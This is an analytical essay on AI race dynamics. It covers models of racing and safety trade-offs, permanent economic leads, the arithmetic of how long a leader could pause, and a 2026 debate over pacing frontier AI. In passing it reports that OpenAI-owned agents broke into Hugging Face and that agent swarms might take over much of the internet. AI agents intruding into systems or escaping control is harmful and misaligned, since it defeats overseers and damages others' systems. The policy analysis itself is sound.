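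A final rule would leave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 available, and the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect. The exemption for online access would let foreign companies distil Chinese models, as American companies accuse Chinese companies of doing with American models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold. Whether it can publish their weights will be an early indication of how automatically licences are granted.

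## Do short leads make rivals race?

Being first is worth less when followers can benefit from the leader's work. Rivals usually hurry even though each would seem to have a good reason to let the other go first. For example, the United States committed itself to the hydrogen bomb within months of learning that its atomic monopoly was over.

Hurrying can still make sense for a government or company that expects to gain a great deal from a lead of a few months, or fears what a rival would do with one. A short lead also gives the rival a real chance of making the breakthrough first. The danger is that competitors will skip testing and other precautions to save time.

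### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

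Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which makes little difference if µ is 10 but can decide the race if µ is 1.

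Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n equally careful teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when the safety level is µ/(en), so the teams settle there, or at complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

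In the version of the model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and short leads make the race dangerous. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The second team would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, which would give it an expected value of 0.2. It gets the same value, half of 0.4, by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level. But with a lead of only 0.05, the leader chooses a safety level of just 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

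The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When all capabilities are known, this happens because the best team's lead over the next best tends to be smaller in a larger field. With µ at 2, that lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

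Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' initial training had improved over time and asked competitors to do the same to help pace the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. In the paper's model, such figures could make a close race more reckless. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and companies can hardly agree to slow down if they can't see how fast the others are going.

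Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, such as giving every team the same enmity towards every other. Readers in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety just to build a working AI. The model also assumes that teams learn nothing from one another and that the race ends with the first success, which is a more serious limitation for technologies that spread.

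If followers could use the winner's work to catch up, the risk could rise or fall. A team that expects to have the same capability a few months later loses less by coming second, which is like lowering e and reduces the risk. But catching up more easily also keeps rivals close together, which increases the risk. Rivals are therefore most likely to race recklessly when they are close and also believe that the winner will keep the advantage.

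### Superiority without security

A country that leads in a technology also faces risks from the countries that follow it. Danzig's CNAS report *Technology Roulette* accepts the US military's reasons for wanting better technology than its adversaries but denies that superiority is the same as security. Superiority helps deter attacks, but deterrence can't prevent accidents. Danzig also expects other countries to acquire new technologies soon after they are invented. By developing a powerful technology, the United States would show others the way to it, and they may have lower safety standards and less money for precautions. If one of them accidentally released a pathogen or computer virus, it could harm Americans too.

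Danzig concludes that pursuing superiority will probably increase the risk of such accidents, although nobody can estimate by how much. He sees little benefit in the common proposal to keep a human "in the loop" of automated systems. He recommends designing systems so that people can recover from failures, and working with adversaries on shared controls, emergency plans and ways to report accidents.

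The events of 2026 support his warning about loss of control more than his ranking of who is careless, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, one of the leaders. His argument is also weaker where a rival would have developed the technology anyway, because American restraint might then delay the accident-prone follower little or not at all.

### Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

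Danzig's argument assumes that followers catch up, but better AI might help its owner pull further ahead. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND study, models two economic blocs after one gains an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work people can). It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have.

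Three feedback loops can make an early lead grow. The best known is recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Sytsma calls its extreme form an intelligence explosion. In the second loop, wider use gives developers data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI attracts more users. In the third, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more.

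The loops work against imitation, which normally closes gaps. If imitation alone would shrink the technology gap by about 14% a year, half of it would disappear in five years. The loop between use and quality can still widen the gap if it is strong enough. In the model, β measures how strongly a lead in use speeds up the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology speeds up use. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and use grow if β times ρ exceeds the product of the rates at which they would otherwise close. If both would close at 0.2 a year, that product is 0.04, so the gaps grow if β and ρ are each slightly above 0.2.

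Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with different assumptions about these strengths. The leader began with a temporary advantage of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the share of simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Investment adjusts quickly | Investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
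| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged, which happened in 20–24% of simulations. On these results, even a three-month head start could matter a great deal if the feedback is strong.

However, the percentages depend heavily on how often a technology lead reinforces itself in the model. Sytsma picked the strength of this feedback at random from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make a lead self-reinforcing, so about five-eighths of the simulations began with such a lead. Roughly 78% of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

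The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much automated research would accelerate software progress. To calculate it, Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain as a lasting gap despite imitation, but offers no evidence for that fraction. If the fraction were an eighth, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.26, and slightly under half of the simulations would start with a self-reinforcing lead.

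There is good reason to think the fraction could be small. If a company uses each model to help build the next and sells access to the newest, a follower could use that model to build its own successor without having paid for the earlier ones. The leader's spending on those earlier models might then help the follower overtake it.

A leader can avoid this by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling a weaker one, as long as nobody steals the better model. But it then gives up some of the income and experience that drive the other two loops. A follower with an equally good model may still be behind, because it needs hardware to run the model and customers to pay for it. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point about DeepSeek, whose R1 closed much of the gap in models but not in infrastructure.

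The model also suggests why a follower might hurry. Sytsma tested a strong attempt to restrict the leader's technology and hardware, beginning once the leader had five times the follower's income. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier worked better, so a government that believed these results would want to act before it was sure the other side was pulling away.

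But the model covers income, not military power, and assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control. So it can't show whether a permanent lead would be worth the accidents that a race for it might cause.

### How long a leader could pause

A lead gives its owner time to stop and work on safety. In an illustration with invented numbers, the leader is L months ahead of a follower that normally keeps pace. When the leader stops, the follower loses a share s of its speed because it no longer has new results or models to copy. It then makes 1 − s months of progress each month, so it catches up after L/(1 − s) months.

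With a six-month lead, the leader can pause for six months if the follower doesn't depend on it (s = 0). It can pause for 12 months if the follower loses half its speed when the leader stops (s = 0.5), and for 30 months if the follower loses four-fifths (s = 0.8). A leader whose rivals mostly copy it can therefore pause for much longer than the length of its lead.

Nobody has measured s for AI. It would probably start low and rise, since the follower could spend the first months copying what the leader had already released. But a shortage of new models to copy might push the follower to do more of its own research, which would lower s again.

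A second firm close to the frontier sharply reduces how long the leader can safely pause. Suppose another American company is two months behind the leader and does its own research, so s is close to zero for it. If the leader pauses, this company overtakes it after two months. The foreign follower can then copy the second company's new models instead of the leader's, so it hardly slows down. The follower passes the paused leader after about six months, even if it would have needed 30 months with every American company stopped.

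The United States as a whole still keeps a four-month lead in this example, because the second company stays that far ahead of the foreign follower. The company that pauses suffers most, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to pause first, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

### The 2026 debate about pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

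Amodei said in 2026 that he had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how they might go wrong. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordinated limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

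By the simple arithmetic above, a six-month lead would gain a year only if followers lost half their speed, and two years only if they lost three-quarters. Even then, every company near the front would have to slow down together. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they do.

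The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for an AI slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with him. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, officials who believe this have a level of enmity, e, close to 1, and greater enmity makes every kind of race more dangerous.

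Anthropic's safety policy makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors. This is prudent for a single company, since pausing without a lead would mostly let someone else get ahead. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Anthropic should lose less time than that, because smaller-scale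 research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a company might accept a much longer wait if its competitors had to wait too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which shows the difficulty of acting alone. The delay did not seem to worry investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

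Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to lead. Amodei partly concedes this. He thinks a leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards safer practices, but also that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, instead argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop AI development, and that rules for frontier companies would protect those already at the top.

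Amodei also wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead over China. He supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly urges democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

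The New Indian Express describes a two-player model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that bears on Bauschard's second question. Unlike the 2013 model, it allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. It has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the follower rushes to overtake it. Amodei wants chip controls to prevent the last of these. In the model, the follower stops rushing if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't stop it. This follows from the model's assumptions, and a real follower without enough chips might be unable to rush. But chip controls could convince China that the United States wants a permanent advantage, which would give China another reason to race.

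Others think the United States could slow down without China's agreement. *America First* questions whether China would then take the lead, arguing that only one country can produce a frontier model. This is most plausible if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, so that s is high. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the more modest claim that most concrete safety demands would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. That is a good argument for testing and safeguards, but not for a pause of a year or two.

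An agreement with China would also need a way to detect cheating. Amodei cites the American–Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them. Evaluators inside the companies could check the training, but China and the United States would each have to let them into their most secret laboratories.

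The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September they took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and in November Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI. Neither step limits how fast either country develops AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times had described Amodei's first proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But the hotline is the kind of reporting system that Danzig recommended in 2018, and both governments can use it without trusting each other to slow down. If the KU Leuven model is right about what makes a follower stop rushing, credible reports of serious accidents could also make it easier to reach a later agreement on pace.
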